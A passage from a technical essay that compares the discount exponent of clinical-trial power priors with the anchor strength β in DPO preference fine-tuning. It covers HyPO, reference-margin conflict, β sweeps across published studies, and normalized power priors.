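The two trials disagree by the same amount in every row. Between a₀ = 1 and a₀ = 0.05, the expected number of successes rises by only 4, but the standard deviation more than doubles. Discounting mostly widens the prior, which then covers results that the old trial gave no reason to expect. When P reaches the conventional 5% threshold, the 100 old patients count as one and a half patients. At a₀ = 0, P would be 1 whatever the new trial had found.

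A discounted prior may pass the check only because it has become too vague for the check to detect a conflict. A statistician who wants to know whether the sources conflict should therefore run the check at a₀ = 1, even if the final analysis will use a smaller exponent.

Papers disagree on whether it is legitimate to widen a prior that conflicts with the data. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) rejects widening, arguing that a more diffuse prior biases the analysis. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) accepts it for the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two outcomes. It lowers the parameter that controls how concentrated the prior is, which is close to what a discount exponent does. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence* offers a compromise in which the analyst lists progressively weaker priors without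 looking at the data, then moves down the list until the conflict disappears. For a power prior, this could be a list of exponents. In the running example, the analyst would end up with an exponent near zero, which effectively leaves out the old trial. Some trial methods instead calculate the exponent from a measure of conflict.

### The reference margin as a measure of conflict

Box's check does not apply directly to preference data, because a reference model does not predict which answer people will choose. DPO starts from a prediction of 50% for every pair, so the check could show that annotators have consistent preferences, but not that those preferences conflict with the reference.

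A negative reference margin is a rough sign that the reference and the preference data conflict. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call pairs with a negative margin "pessimistic" and measure how common they are in UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training pairs. They tried three versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3 as the reference: the pretrained model, a supervised fine-tuned version, and a version they had trained further with SimPO. SimPO is a preference fine-tuning method that uses no reference and trains the policy margin directly.

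The better-trained references had negative margins less often, but about 45% of pairs were in conflict even with the SimPO-trained one. If the reference's probabilities were unrelated to the labels, about 50% of pairs would be in conflict, so the reference and the labels are closer to being unrelated than to being opposed.

### Premature satisfaction

Yuan and colleagues argue that DPO handles these conflicting pairs badly. Each pair pushes the policy margin, m, upwards with a force proportional to

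w = σ(−β(m − m_ref))

The weight w starts at 0.5, when the policy equals the reference, and shrinks as the policy improves on it. In their example, β = 1 and the reference margin is −3. If training raises the policy margin to −1, the policy still gives the rejected answer 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one, but m − m_ref is already 2, so the weight has dropped to 0.12. They call this "premature satisfaction". DPO reduces the weight because the policy has improved relative to the reference, even though it still ranks the rejected answer higher.

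The fix, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces m_ref in the loss with max(0, m_ref), so a negative reference margin counts as zero and a positive one stays the same. In the example, the weight rises sixfold to σ(1) = 0.73 and stays at or above 0.5 until the policy ranks the preferred answer first.

How much premature satisfaction matters depends on β. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their controlled comparison of the two methods. At that value, the margins in the example would give weights of 0.495 under DPO and 0.502 under HyPO, and the effect would be significant only for pairs with margins of many tens of nats. Such margins are possible because they are sums over all the tokens in an answer, but the example exaggerates the effect for a typical β.

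HyPO also changes what β does. In the running example for fine-tuning, the reference gives A a probability of 0.2 and annotators prefer A 80% of the time. Minimising each loss gives these probabilities for A:

| β | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Very large | Approaches 0.2 | Approaches 0.5 |

Under HyPO, A remains more likely than B at every β. A very strong anchor keeps the policy near an even split between A and B rather than near the reference.

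HyPO is like a power prior whose exponent on the reference is 1 when the reference agrees with the label and 0 when it disagrees, though Yuan and colleagues do not make this comparison. A statistician who borrowed from an old trial only when it supported the new one would overstate the evidence, and HyPO uses the reference in a similar way. This may be acceptable, since developers mostly want a good model rather than an unbiased estimate, but the theory of the power prior does not justify how HyPO handles conflict.

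### What HyPO achieves

Yuan and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO, SimPO and several other methods on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In both benchmarks, GPT-4 judges a model's answers against those of a fixed competitor. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, with the AlpacaEval figures corrected for answer length.

| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
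| Mistral 7B Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 22.6 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| | Arena-Hard | 7.9 | 11.2 | 13.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 35.1 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| | Arena-Hard | 15.4 | 20.5 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 24.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| | Arena-Hard | 23.0 | 30.1 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.9 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| | Arena-Hard | 31.5 | 32.1 | 35.2 |

They report average relative improvements of 41.2% over DPO and 15.1% over SimPO. Relative figures make gains from a low base look large (the rise from 7.9 to 13.9 counts as 76%). On the length-corrected AlpacaEval scores alone, the average improvement over DPO is about 30%. HyPO still did best in every row.

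The HyPO in this table differs from DPO in more than the clipping. It uses a SimPO-trained model as its reference, and it subtracts a further constant of 10 from the margin to make training push harder, which Yuan and colleagues call a "home advantage". They removed these additions to see how much each contributed. For Llama 3 8B Base on AlpacaEval 2, the results were:

| Version | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate |
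|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| Clipping alone | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Clipping and home advantage | 29.3 | 27.1 |
| Clipping and better reference | 33.2 | 32.5 |
| All three | 34.7 | 33.6 |

Clipping alone accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points gained on the length-corrected measure. With clipping alone, HyPO scores below SimPO's 30.7 on that measure but above SimPO's 26.2 on the raw one. The ablation doesn't include plain DPO with the SimPO-trained reference, so it can't show how much of the remaining gain would have come without clipping.

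The run with clipping alone is the best evidence about the mechanism, because it started from the same model as DPO and used the same settings. Clipping raised the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%, and the resulting model won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons with the DPO model. This supports the claim that conflicting pairs make DPO less effective. But with clipping, the policy still ranked about two-fifths of the held-out pairs incorrectly at the end of training.

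Loosening the anchor may also have made the models worse at maths. Across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the full version of HyPO had the highest average in three of the four settings. But on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it scored below the starting model in all four settings and below DPO in three. The largest drop was for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which fell from 74.8% to 70.3% with HyPO and to 73.5% with DPO. Preference data made up of general instructions may not contain much about arithmetic, and that is where one would want the reference to have the most influence.

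### Length and ranking accuracy

A negative margin may reflect only a difference in length, rather than a conflict between the reference and the label. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, and people often prefer the longer answer. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens with an average log probability of −0.9, and the rejected one has 150 tokens with an average of −1.0. The preferred answer is more predictable per token, but the totals are −180 and −150. The margin is therefore −30, which means the reference assigns the rejected answer about ten trillion times the probability of the preferred one.

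In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. On the AlpacaFarm validation data, four preference-tuned models scored between 40% and 42%, worse than chance. When the researchers divided each log probability by the length of the answer, the same models scored 53% or 54%, slightly better than chance.

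Yuan and colleagues did not correct for length when they counted conflicting pairs, so some of their 45% probably reflects length alone. Correcting for it would make the margin a better measure of disagreement about content, but not a better measure of how the model behaves. Chen and colleagues caution that nobody knows how to generate text from length-corrected probabilities, and a model that gives a long answer a low total probability will rarely produce that exact answer.

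Even apart from the problem of length, reference models rank answers poorly. Chen and colleagues tested ten, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, and found low accuracy on nearly all the common preference datasets. Fine-tuning several pretrained models on the preferred answers hardly helped. They point out that this kind of training contains no information about which of two answers is better. An old trial and a new one both measure how many patients recover, whereas a supervised fine-tuned model has only learned to imitate good answers, so its margin is at best an indirect sign of quality.

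Preference fine-tuning does little to correct the reference's ranking errors. On AlpacaFarm, Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracies of 40% to 42% for the four tuned models. Perfect optimisation would have given them median accuracies of 93% to 99% over the values of β considered. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the DPO objective and prove that even mild errors in the reference's ranking can be almost impossible for DPO to reverse, which agrees with Yuan and colleagues' account of premature satisfaction. But they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. They found that it rises with win rate early in training, while the policy is still close to the reference, but that the two move in opposite directions once the policy has moved too far away. A developer who tries to eliminate negative margins could therefore make the model worse.

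### Wanted and unwanted conflict

Developers often fine-tune a model because its behavior conflicts with annotators' preferences, whereas conflict in a trial is a warning that the old patients may not resemble the new ones. If the reference model tends to give evasive answers and annotators prefer direct ones, many pairs will have negative margins, and the developer will want the trained model to follow the labels.

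The labels can also be wrong, as when an annotator prefers a confident falsehood to a correct answer that the reference favours. Premature satisfaction then limits the damage from the bad label, whereas HyPO trains the model harder towards the wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues concede that their method assumes generally reliable labels and may amplify severe label noise.

A rough calculation suggests how often this might happen. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, and label errors are independent of the reference's errors. If 45% of pairs are in conflict, the reference must rank 58% of pairs correctly. About 26% of the conflicting pairs would then have wrong labels, compared with 15% of the others. On these assumptions, overriding the reference is right about three times in four, and a negative margin is only a weak sign of a bad label. If the reference ranked 80% of pairs correctly, half of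 the conflicting pairs would have wrong labels, and clipping would do as much harm as good.

A developer could check the assumptions by sending random samples of conflicting and non-conflicting pairs to several new annotators and comparing how often the majority overturns the original label. A little over 200 pairs of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as 26% versus 15%. New labels cannot reveal mistakes that most annotators share, such as a common misconception, so factual questions would need experts or a reliable source.

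Rating the preferred answers on their own would also help, because neither a label nor a negative margin shows whether the preferred answer is good or only the better of two poor ones. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of preferred and rejected answers separately. Better preferred answers consistently improved the trained model, while changing the rejected ones made little difference. Raising the quality of both answers still helped when the gap between them stayed constant. This suggests that overriding the reference is worthwhile when the preferred answer is good, but risky when both answers are poor.

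Finally, the developer can look at where the conflicts occur. If they persist after correcting for length and occur mostly in the kinds of answer fine-tuning is meant to change, they are probably wanted. Conflicts on arithmetic or settled facts are more suspect. No published study seems to have tested whether sorting conflicts this way leads to a better choice of anchor.

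## Choosing a fixed strength

The simplest approach is to pick one strength in advance and keep it. Statisticians now have a formula for the best exponent, under one definition of "best", but developers have no formula for β and choose it by trial and error.

### A formula for the discount exponent

The theorem of Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha justifies the form of the power prior at any a₀, but it does not determine which a₀ to use. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, chooses the value that gives the best predictions of the new trial.

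Predictive risk scores a forecaster who predicts each new patient's outcome in turn, using the discounted old trial and the new patients so far. The loss for each patient is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The risk is the forecaster's average total loss minus that of someone who knew the true success rate. A risk of 3 nats means roughly that the forecaster's probability for the whole sequence of outcomes is too low by a factor of e³, or about 20.

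The exponent with the lowest risk is

a₀* = d / (2·N₀·D + d)

- d is the number of parameters in the model. A single success rate has d = 1.
- N₀ is the number of patients in the old trial.
- D is the KL divergence of the old trial's true distribution from the new one's, in nats per patient. It is zero if the two populations respond identically.

The exponent is 1 when D = 0, so the analyst should pool the trials. The exponent falls as the populations differ more and as the old trial gets larger.

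The formula comes from an approximation to the risk. With N new patients, it is

R(a₀) ≈ (d/2)·log(N / (a₀N₀)) + a₀·N₀·D + a₀·d/2 + constant

The first term is the loss from having to learn the parameters from the new patients. A stronger prior reduces this loss only slowly, by 0.35 nats per parameter each time a₀ doubles.

The second term is the bias, the error from centring the prior on the wrong value. It equals the number of borrowed patients times the divergence per patient, so it doubles when a₀ doubles.

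The third term is noise. An estimate from the old trial fits both the true rate and some of that trial's random variation. By Wilks' theorem, this raises the old data's log likelihood above its value at the true parameters by d/2 on average, and the power prior includes a fraction a₀ of that excess. The constant includes a comparison of how informative one patient is in each trial, which does not depend on a₀.

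At the minimum, the slope of the risk is zero:

−d/(2a₀) + N₀D + d/2 = 0

Solving for a₀ gives the formula.

### The cap on borrowed patients

Multiplying the best exponent by N₀ gives the best effective sample size, E*. Reznik writes the result as a sum of reciprocals:

1/E* = 1/N₀ + 2D/d

However large the old trial, E* stays below d/(2D). Any real difference between the populations therefore limits how many old patients are worth borrowing.

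Suppose the true success rate was 30% in the old trial and is 50% now. The divergence is 0.3·log(0.3/0.5) + 0.7·log(0.7/0.5) = 0.082 nats per patient, and the cap is 1/(2 × 0.082), or about six patients. With 1,000 old patients the formula gives an exponent of 0.006, which is also worth six patients. Reznik computed the risks exactly for this and other cases, with 4,096 new patients and a current rate of 50%:

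| Old rate | Old patients | Best exponent, by formula | Patients borrowed | Lowest risk (nats) | Risk with full borrowing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | 0.108 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 30% | 200 | 0.030 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 17.2 |
| 30% | 1,000 | 0.006 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 67.4 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 0.024 | 24 | 2.6 | 17.0 |
| 45% | 1,000 | 0.091 | 91 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

Increasing the old trial from 50 patients to 1,000 barely changes how much the analyst should borrow, but it makes the loss from full borrowing ten times as large. A loss of 67.4 nats means the forecaster's probability for the new results is too low by a factor of about 10²⁹.

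The table leaves out the risk of ignoring the old trial, which an expansion in Reznik's appendix puts at about 3.9 nats in all five cases. Full borrowing is worse than no borrowing in every row, even when the rates differ by only five points. Compared with no borrowing, perfect discounting lowers the risk by only 0.7 nats in the 30% cases and 2 nats in the 45% case. When the populations differ, most of the benefit of choosing a₀ well comes from avoiding a value that is far too high.

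### How accurate the exponent has to be

The analyst does not know D, so the exponent will usually be somewhat wrong. If it is c times the best value, the risk rises by (d/2)(c − 1 − log c):

| Exponent relative to the best | Extra risk per parameter (nats) |
|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.70 |
| Half | 0.10 |
| Double | 0.15 |
| Triple | 0.45 |
| Ten times | 3.35 |

The optimum is flat because a slightly higher exponent raises the risk from bias and noise about as much as it lowers the risk from learning. Reznik concludes that an estimate of D correct to an order of magnitude is enough. That seems right if the estimate is off by a factor of two or three in either direction, or is ten times too high. But in the example with 1,000 old patients, an estimate ten times too low would make the analyst borrow about 57 patients instead of six. This would roughly double the risk, to well above the 3.9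 nats from ignoring the old trial. An analyst in doubt should therefore assume the larger difference.

D can be hard to estimate even roughly, as with the REBYOTA placebo arms. If the observed success rates of 44.2% and 62.4% were the true ones, D would be 0.068 and the best exponent for the 43 old patients would be 0.15, which would count them as about six patients. If the true rates differed by only five points, the exponent of about 0.7 that matches the actual analysis would be close to the best choice. That gap is only 1.4 standard errors below the observed one, so the two trials alone cannot rule out either exponent.

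Reznik suggests estimating D from the spread among several historical studies, or taking it from the scenarios statisticians already simulate when designing a trial. Estimating D from the new data would make the exponent adaptive, and a fully adaptive version of the rule is still an open problem.

### Keeping all the old data, at a constant weight

An analyst who wants only six patients' worth of old data could pick six old patients at random and count them in full. Reznik shows that discounting the whole trial to that weight is better, by up to half a nat per parameter. The two priors are equally wide but have different centres. If the old rate is 30%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points among six patients and 1.4 points among 1,000. Discounting centres the prior on the more precise estimate while giving the old data only six patients' weight.

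Reznik proves that one exponent is approximately best for predicting every new patient, from the first to the last, so there is no need to borrow less as new patients accumulate by lowering the exponent. Bayesian updating already reduces the old trial's influence. A prior worth six patients accounts for half of the estimate after six new patients and a tenth after 54. Lowering the exponent as well would count the same effect twice. In exact calculations for the 30% and 50% rates, the best number of borrowed patients was 6.00 whether the forecaster had already seen 8 new patients or 512.

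This result assumes that the difference between the trials stays constant. Reznik notes that if the new trial's success rate drifts, it can make sense to discount earlier patients within that trial too. When the old and new rates are far apart, the best exponent also changes slowly as patients accumulate, but this is unimportant because the optimum is flat.

Even for trials, the formula is exact only for outcomes in a fixed number of categories, such as recovered or not. It is an approximation for other smooth models, and it does not cover survival studies in which some patients leave before their outcome is known. It also optimises the exponent for prediction, but a regulator may care more about false positives or the error in the estimated treatment effect, and those priorities could call for a different exponent.

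### Early sweeps of the anchor coefficient

Developers usually choose β with a sweep, in which they train the same model at several values and compare the results. InstructGPT's developers did this in 2022, asking labellers to rate the answers. Ratings were poor with β at 0 and at 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

They also tested whether a stronger anchor could prevent preference fine-tuning from lowering accuracy on standard language benchmarks. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model and the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference, they raised β to 2, a hundred times the default. Scores on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuADv2, never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Mixing pretraining text into the objective worked better, reversing the declines on both tests with little loss of reward. The KL penalty compares the two models only on answers to the training prompts, so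 it may do little to protect skills that those prompts don't use.

For DPO, the most informative early sweep comes from Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral and Llama 2, on UltraFeedback. The Llama 2 version is called Tulu 2. First they used each model as its own reference, as developers normally do. Then they replaced the reference with a stronger model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with dashes for values they did not test:

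| β | Mistral, own reference | Tulu 2, own reference | Mistral, with Mistral Instruct v0.2 | Tulu 2, with Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | – | 18.7 | 9.8 |
| 1 | – | – | 20.3 | 11.2 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 19.6 | 10.3 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | – | – |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 17.2 | 9.2 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate | 15.3 | 3.3 |

Before preference training, Mistral scored 7.6 and Tulu 2 scored 8.5. With their own references, both did best at a β of 0.01 or 0.02, well below the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for the same models. The benchmark has only 804 prompts, so differences of a point or less mean little, but the drop at a β of 0.005 is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts.

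With the stronger references, the best β rose to 1. In a third experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral again, using a copy that had already been through DPO as the reference. The best β was also 1.

A statistician would expect this pattern, because the reference should get more weight when it is closer to what the new data favour. A model that already scores well on AlpacaEval is probably closer to the UltraFeedback preferences, since GPT-4 judged both. A simpler explanation is that, at a high β, DPO trains the policy to reproduce the reference's margins, so the policy partly imitates the better model. Mistral Instruct v0.2 scores 20.6 on its own, and the policy anchored to it reached 20.3.

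A stronger reference did not always help. Llama 3 70B scores 34.4, far above Mistral Instruct, but Mistral reached only 15.4 with Llama 3 70B as the reference, less than with its own reference. With Mistral Instruct as the reference, Tulu 2 never exceeded 7.9, below its score before preference training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must also resemble the model in training. Both successful pairings were within a family, since the two Mistral models share a base model and Tulu 2 descends from Llama 2. Liu and colleagues could not say how to measure the resemblance, because the KL divergence between two language models is hard to estimate reliably. A developer therefore lacks even a rough value for the quantity that Reznik's formula needs most.

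### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

Sweeps remain the standard method. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) swept β together with the learning rate and batch size for three forms of DPO.

Several recent sweeps have found an optimum between the extremes. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, collecting new preferences in each. The final results were:

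| β | Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts | GSM8K (maths) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.3 | 77.3 | 63.1 |
| 0.03 | 92.8 | 78.4 | 63.2 |
| 0.01 | 92.1 | 77.8 | 63.1 |

The middle value of β scored best on all three measures, but the margins were very small, so the main lesson is that β mattered little over a tenfold range. Zhang and colleagues changed the weight on their exploration bonus along with β, so the comparison does not isolate the anchor's effect. The preference model used to compute the win rate also supplied the training labels, so exploiting that model's errors would not have lowered a policy's win rate.

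*Learning When to Plan* (2025) found a similar plateau when training Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning to play the survival game Crafter. A strength of 0.1 worked best, and performance was much the same up to 0.2. At 0.05, the model tended to plan once at the start of the game and never again, while at 0.3 it kept attempting invalid actions.

Sometimes the best strength in a sweep is at the end of the range tested. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models with online DPO, in which a judge model compares fresh answers from the policy throughout training. They tried five strengths from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the smallest gave the best stories according to a larger judge that played no direct part in the training. The peak Elo rating rose from 357 to 1,122, and the best strength might be lower still. *AGPO* (2026) found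 that the best strength can be zero in reinforcement learning on maths problems.

At the other extreme, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, got their best DPO result at β = 5. They gave a small Qwen model addition and subtraction problems that it could already solve, and had it pick the better of two correct solutions. Its choices agreed only weakly with a stronger model's. The untuned model solved 10.6% of the harder test problems at the first attempt. DPO on the noisy pairs lowered this to 5.1% at β = 0.1 and raised it to 13.6% in the best configuration, at β = 5. Hiss and colleagues suggest that noisy pairs need a stronger anchor, which agrees with the earlier finding by Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino that the reference should have more influence when the reward is less accurate.

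The quality of the feedback may explain much of this spread. The correctness of a maths answer is a reliable signal, unlike a small model's assessment of its own correct solutions. The timing of the feedback probably matters too. In online training, the policy's new mistakes can lower its reward, whereas a fixed set of pairs provides no feedback on other answers. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared the two approaches on a task that requires a strict output format. With a weak anchor, DPO on fixed pairs often led to format errors, while an online method that penalised every format error led to none, even at β = 0.

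### Comparing values across methods

Some values of β that look very different are nearly equivalent because they are used with different versions of the DPO loss. The standard version sums each answer's log-ratio between policy and reference over its tokens, but a common variant divides this sum by the number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses this variant with β = 5, as does one experiment in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026).

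For two answers of 250 tokens each, dividing each sum by the length and multiplying by 5 is the same as multiplying the sum by 0.02. A β of 5 in the variant is therefore about as strong as the best values that Liu and colleagues found with the standard loss. The equivalent β in the standard loss is 0.05 for answers of 100 tokens and 0.005 for answers of 1,000. Before copying a value from another project, a developer should check whether the loss sums or averages over tokens and how long the answers were.

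### What carries over from the formula

Two ideas from the trial formula seem to hold for β, at least loosely. A closer reference should get more weight, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, and a rough value is often good enough. With Mistral Instruct as the reference, changing β a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10, moved the win rate by only 1.5 points.

However, the plateau can end abruptly on the side of weak anchoring, where the formula doesn't predict it. Borrowing too much is the worse mistake in a trial, but in DPO with the usual reference, anchoring too weakly was worse. Mistral lost 4 points when β was half its best value and 2 points when it was ten times that value. The difference probably arises because lowering a₀ to zero leaves the new trial's own estimate, whereas lowering β to zero pushes the policy to certainty. When in doubt, a statistician should therefore favor a smaller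 a₀, and a developer using DPO on fixed pairs a larger β.

Pollanen (2026) argues in *The Viscosity of Logic* that results can also change sharply in the middle of the range. In a sweep of 13 values on Mistral 7B, the average score on three logic questions was positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 but negative at 0.009 and at most other values. This may be mostly noise, because the positive scores were between 0.04 and 0.16, and the scores of five runs at a nearby β that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of 0.13. Still, these results are a good reason not to trust a single run at each value.

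The formula itself does not carry over to language models, because its inputs have no clear meaning there. The Mistral model in these experiments has 7 billion parameters, and its supervised fine-tuning used about 200,000 conversations. Even if D were 1,000 nats per conversation, an enormous difference, the best exponent would be 0.95, or nearly full borrowing, with d equal to 7 billion. If only one direction in parameter space mattered, so that d = 1, the best exponent would be a few billionths. The theory gives no rule for choosing between these counts, or for deciding whether N₀ should include the trillions of tokens from pretraining. D is also unclear, because a divergence is defined between two distributions over the same thing, while the old data are answers and the new data are choices between answers.

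The proof also relies on conditions that a language model does not meet:

- Every parameter must have its own effect on the predictions. In a neural network, many different settings of the parameters produce the same output.
- The old data must determine the parameters well enough for the estimate to be approximately normal around the true value. A network with more parameters than training examples has no single best estimate, and developers stop training before reaching one anyway.
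- The borrowed observations must be numerous, but few compared with the new ones. A reference model has no count of borrowed observations to compare.

Reznik's argument against a decaying exponent does not apply to β either, because it relies on the old data's influence fading automatically, and the KL penalty's influence does not.

For now, the trial theory can mainly help a developer design the sweep. If the optimum is about as flat as the formula implies, values three times apart are close enough, since one of them will be within a factor of 1.7 of the best. For the standard DPO loss, a grid of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 would cover most of the best values reported here. Noisy labels or a stronger reference from the same family are reasons to extend the grid upwards, and reliable online feedback is a reason to extend it downwards. If the best score comes at either end, the optimum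 may lie outside the grid, and the developer should add values at that end until the scores begin to fall.

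## Letting the data set the exponent in clinical trials

The best fixed exponent depends on how much the old and new populations differ, and an analyst seldom knows this before the new trial. Many methods therefore use the new results to help set how much to borrow. In *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026) found 184 Bayesian borrowing methods in the literature up to June 2025, of which 164 adapt the discount to the observed agreement between the data sets. Some of these treat the exponent as unknown and give it a prior. Others calculate it from a measure of agreement or replace it with a model of how trials differ.

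### The joint power prior and its flaw

Ibrahim and Chen's original paper already included a version with an unknown exponent. This joint power prior multiplies the ordinary power prior by a prior for a₀, usually a beta distribution:

p(θ, a₀ | D₀) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^a₀ · p₀(θ) · p(a₀)

Ye, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*, explain the problem with leaving the power prior unnormalized when its exponent, a₀, is unknown. Two analysts can write the likelihood of the same data with different constants in front. For 20 recoveries among 100 patients, one might use the probability of the exact sequence of outcomes, θ²⁰(1−θ)⁸⁰. The other might use the probability of the count, which is larger by a factor of about 5 × 10²⁰, the number of possible orders. The prior raises this factor to the power a₀, giving (5 × 10²⁰)^a₀. This is a constant when a₀ is fixed, so it cancels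 when the analyst rescales the posterior, but when a₀ is unknown it does not cancel and favours large values of a₀.

Suppose 10 of 50 new patients recover, which matches the old trial's rate of 20%. With uniform priors for θ and a₀, the exponent's posterior mean is 0.02 for the analyst who uses the sequence and 0.29 for the one who uses the count. The first analyst counts the old trial as 2 patients and the second counts it as 29, although both have the same data and priors.

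Both values are below the prior mean of 0.5, even though the trials agree perfectly. The probability of a particular sequence of 100 outcomes is at most about e⁻⁵⁰, so raising a₀ by 0.1 multiplies the old likelihood by about e⁻⁵. This counts against large exponents even before the new trial enrolls any patients. Ye and colleagues note that estimates of the exponent tend to be close to zero in practice.

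### The normalized power prior

Duan and colleagues proposed a correction in 2006. The normalized power prior divides by a function of the exponent:

p(θ, a₀ | D₀) = [L(θ | D₀)^a₀ · p₀(θ) / C(a₀)] · p(a₀)

C(a₀) = ∫ L(θ | D₀)^a₀ · p₀(θ) dθ

C(a₀) is called the normalising constant, although it varies with a₀. It makes the part in square brackets a proper probability distribution for θ at every exponent, so the old data alone can no longer change the prior for a₀. Any constant multiplying the likelihood now cancels, because it appears in both the numerator and C(a₀).

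The new data then update the exponent:

p(a₀ | D, D₀) ∝ p(a₀) · ∫ L(θ | D) · p(θ | D₀, a₀) dθ

The integral is the prior predictive probability from Box's check, calculated with the old trial discounted by a₀. Exponents gain weight if they predicted the new results well. The posterior mean of a₀ is 0.56 with 10 recoveries among 50 new patients, whichever form of the likelihood the analyst uses, and 0.02 with 40 recoveries.

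*Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) points out that the joint and normalized versions give the same posterior for θ at any given exponent. They differ only in how they weight the exponents, and so in how much they borrow on average.

### Why perfect agreement does not lead to pooling

An average exponent of 0.56 seems low for two trials with identical success rates. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2023) shows that enrolling more patients would not raise it much.

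Their example uses two trials comparing the antibiotics fidaxomicin and vancomycin against *Clostridioides difficile*. In the old trial, 70.9% of patients responded to fidaxomicin and 60.6% to vancomycin. In the new one, the figures were 71.5% and 61.5%. The log risk ratios are 0.16 and 0.15, each with a standard error of 0.06, so the difference between the trials is much smaller than its standard error. Yet the posterior for a₀ hardly differs from the uniform prior.

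The formula for two identical estimates shows why. With normally distributed estimates and a flat initial prior for the effect, the posterior is

p(a₀ | D, D₀) ∝ p(a₀) · √(a₀ / (a₀ + c))

where c is the size of the new trial divided by that of the old one. The number of patients enters only through this ratio. Two trials of 10,000 patients in perfect agreement say no more about the exponent than two trials of 100. With a uniform prior and equal trials, the mean of a₀ is 0.58, and it rises only to 0.6 as the new trial grows without limit. More generally, a Beta(p, q) prior can become at best Beta(p + ½, q).

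For the antibiotics, this gives the combined estimate a standard error of about 0.049, compared with 0.060 from ignoring the old trial and 0.042 from pooling it fully.

Pawel and colleagues suggest that how much we can learn about a₀ depends on the number of data sets rather than the number of patients. Two trials provide only one comparison, which cannot establish that trials of this kind generally agree.

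### Why any difference drives the exponent to zero

Disagreement has the opposite effect. In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) prove that if two trials' sample sizes grow in a fixed ratio while their estimates stay a fixed distance apart, the posterior for a₀ concentrates at zero, however small the distance. The proof covers generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression.

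The normal case shows the mechanism. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and the two means differ by δ, the posterior contains the factor

exp(−n₀a₀δ² / (2(1 + a₀/c)))

where n₀ is the size of the old trial. For any a₀ above zero, this factor shrinks exponentially as n₀ grows. The square-root factor from the case of perfect agreement does not change with n₀, so it cannot compensate.

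The theorem describes very large trials, and in smaller ones the discount can be weak. Pawel and colleagues calculate the posterior for a₀ when the new trial is perfectly precise and the old estimate is three standard errors away from the new one. The posterior peaks at about 0.1, and with a uniform prior its mean is still 0.31.

Shen and colleagues also extend the result for perfect agreement to models with several parameters. With equal trials and identical covariates, the square root becomes (a₀/(a₀ + 1))^(d/2), where d is the number of parameters. For a uniform prior, the mean exponent is 0.58 with one parameter and 0.80 with ten. It approaches 1 only as d increases without limit.

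### Which of the two results matters

Reznik considers the collapse to zero correct because the best exponent also falls to zero as the old trial grows, which keeps the number of borrowed patients at its cap.

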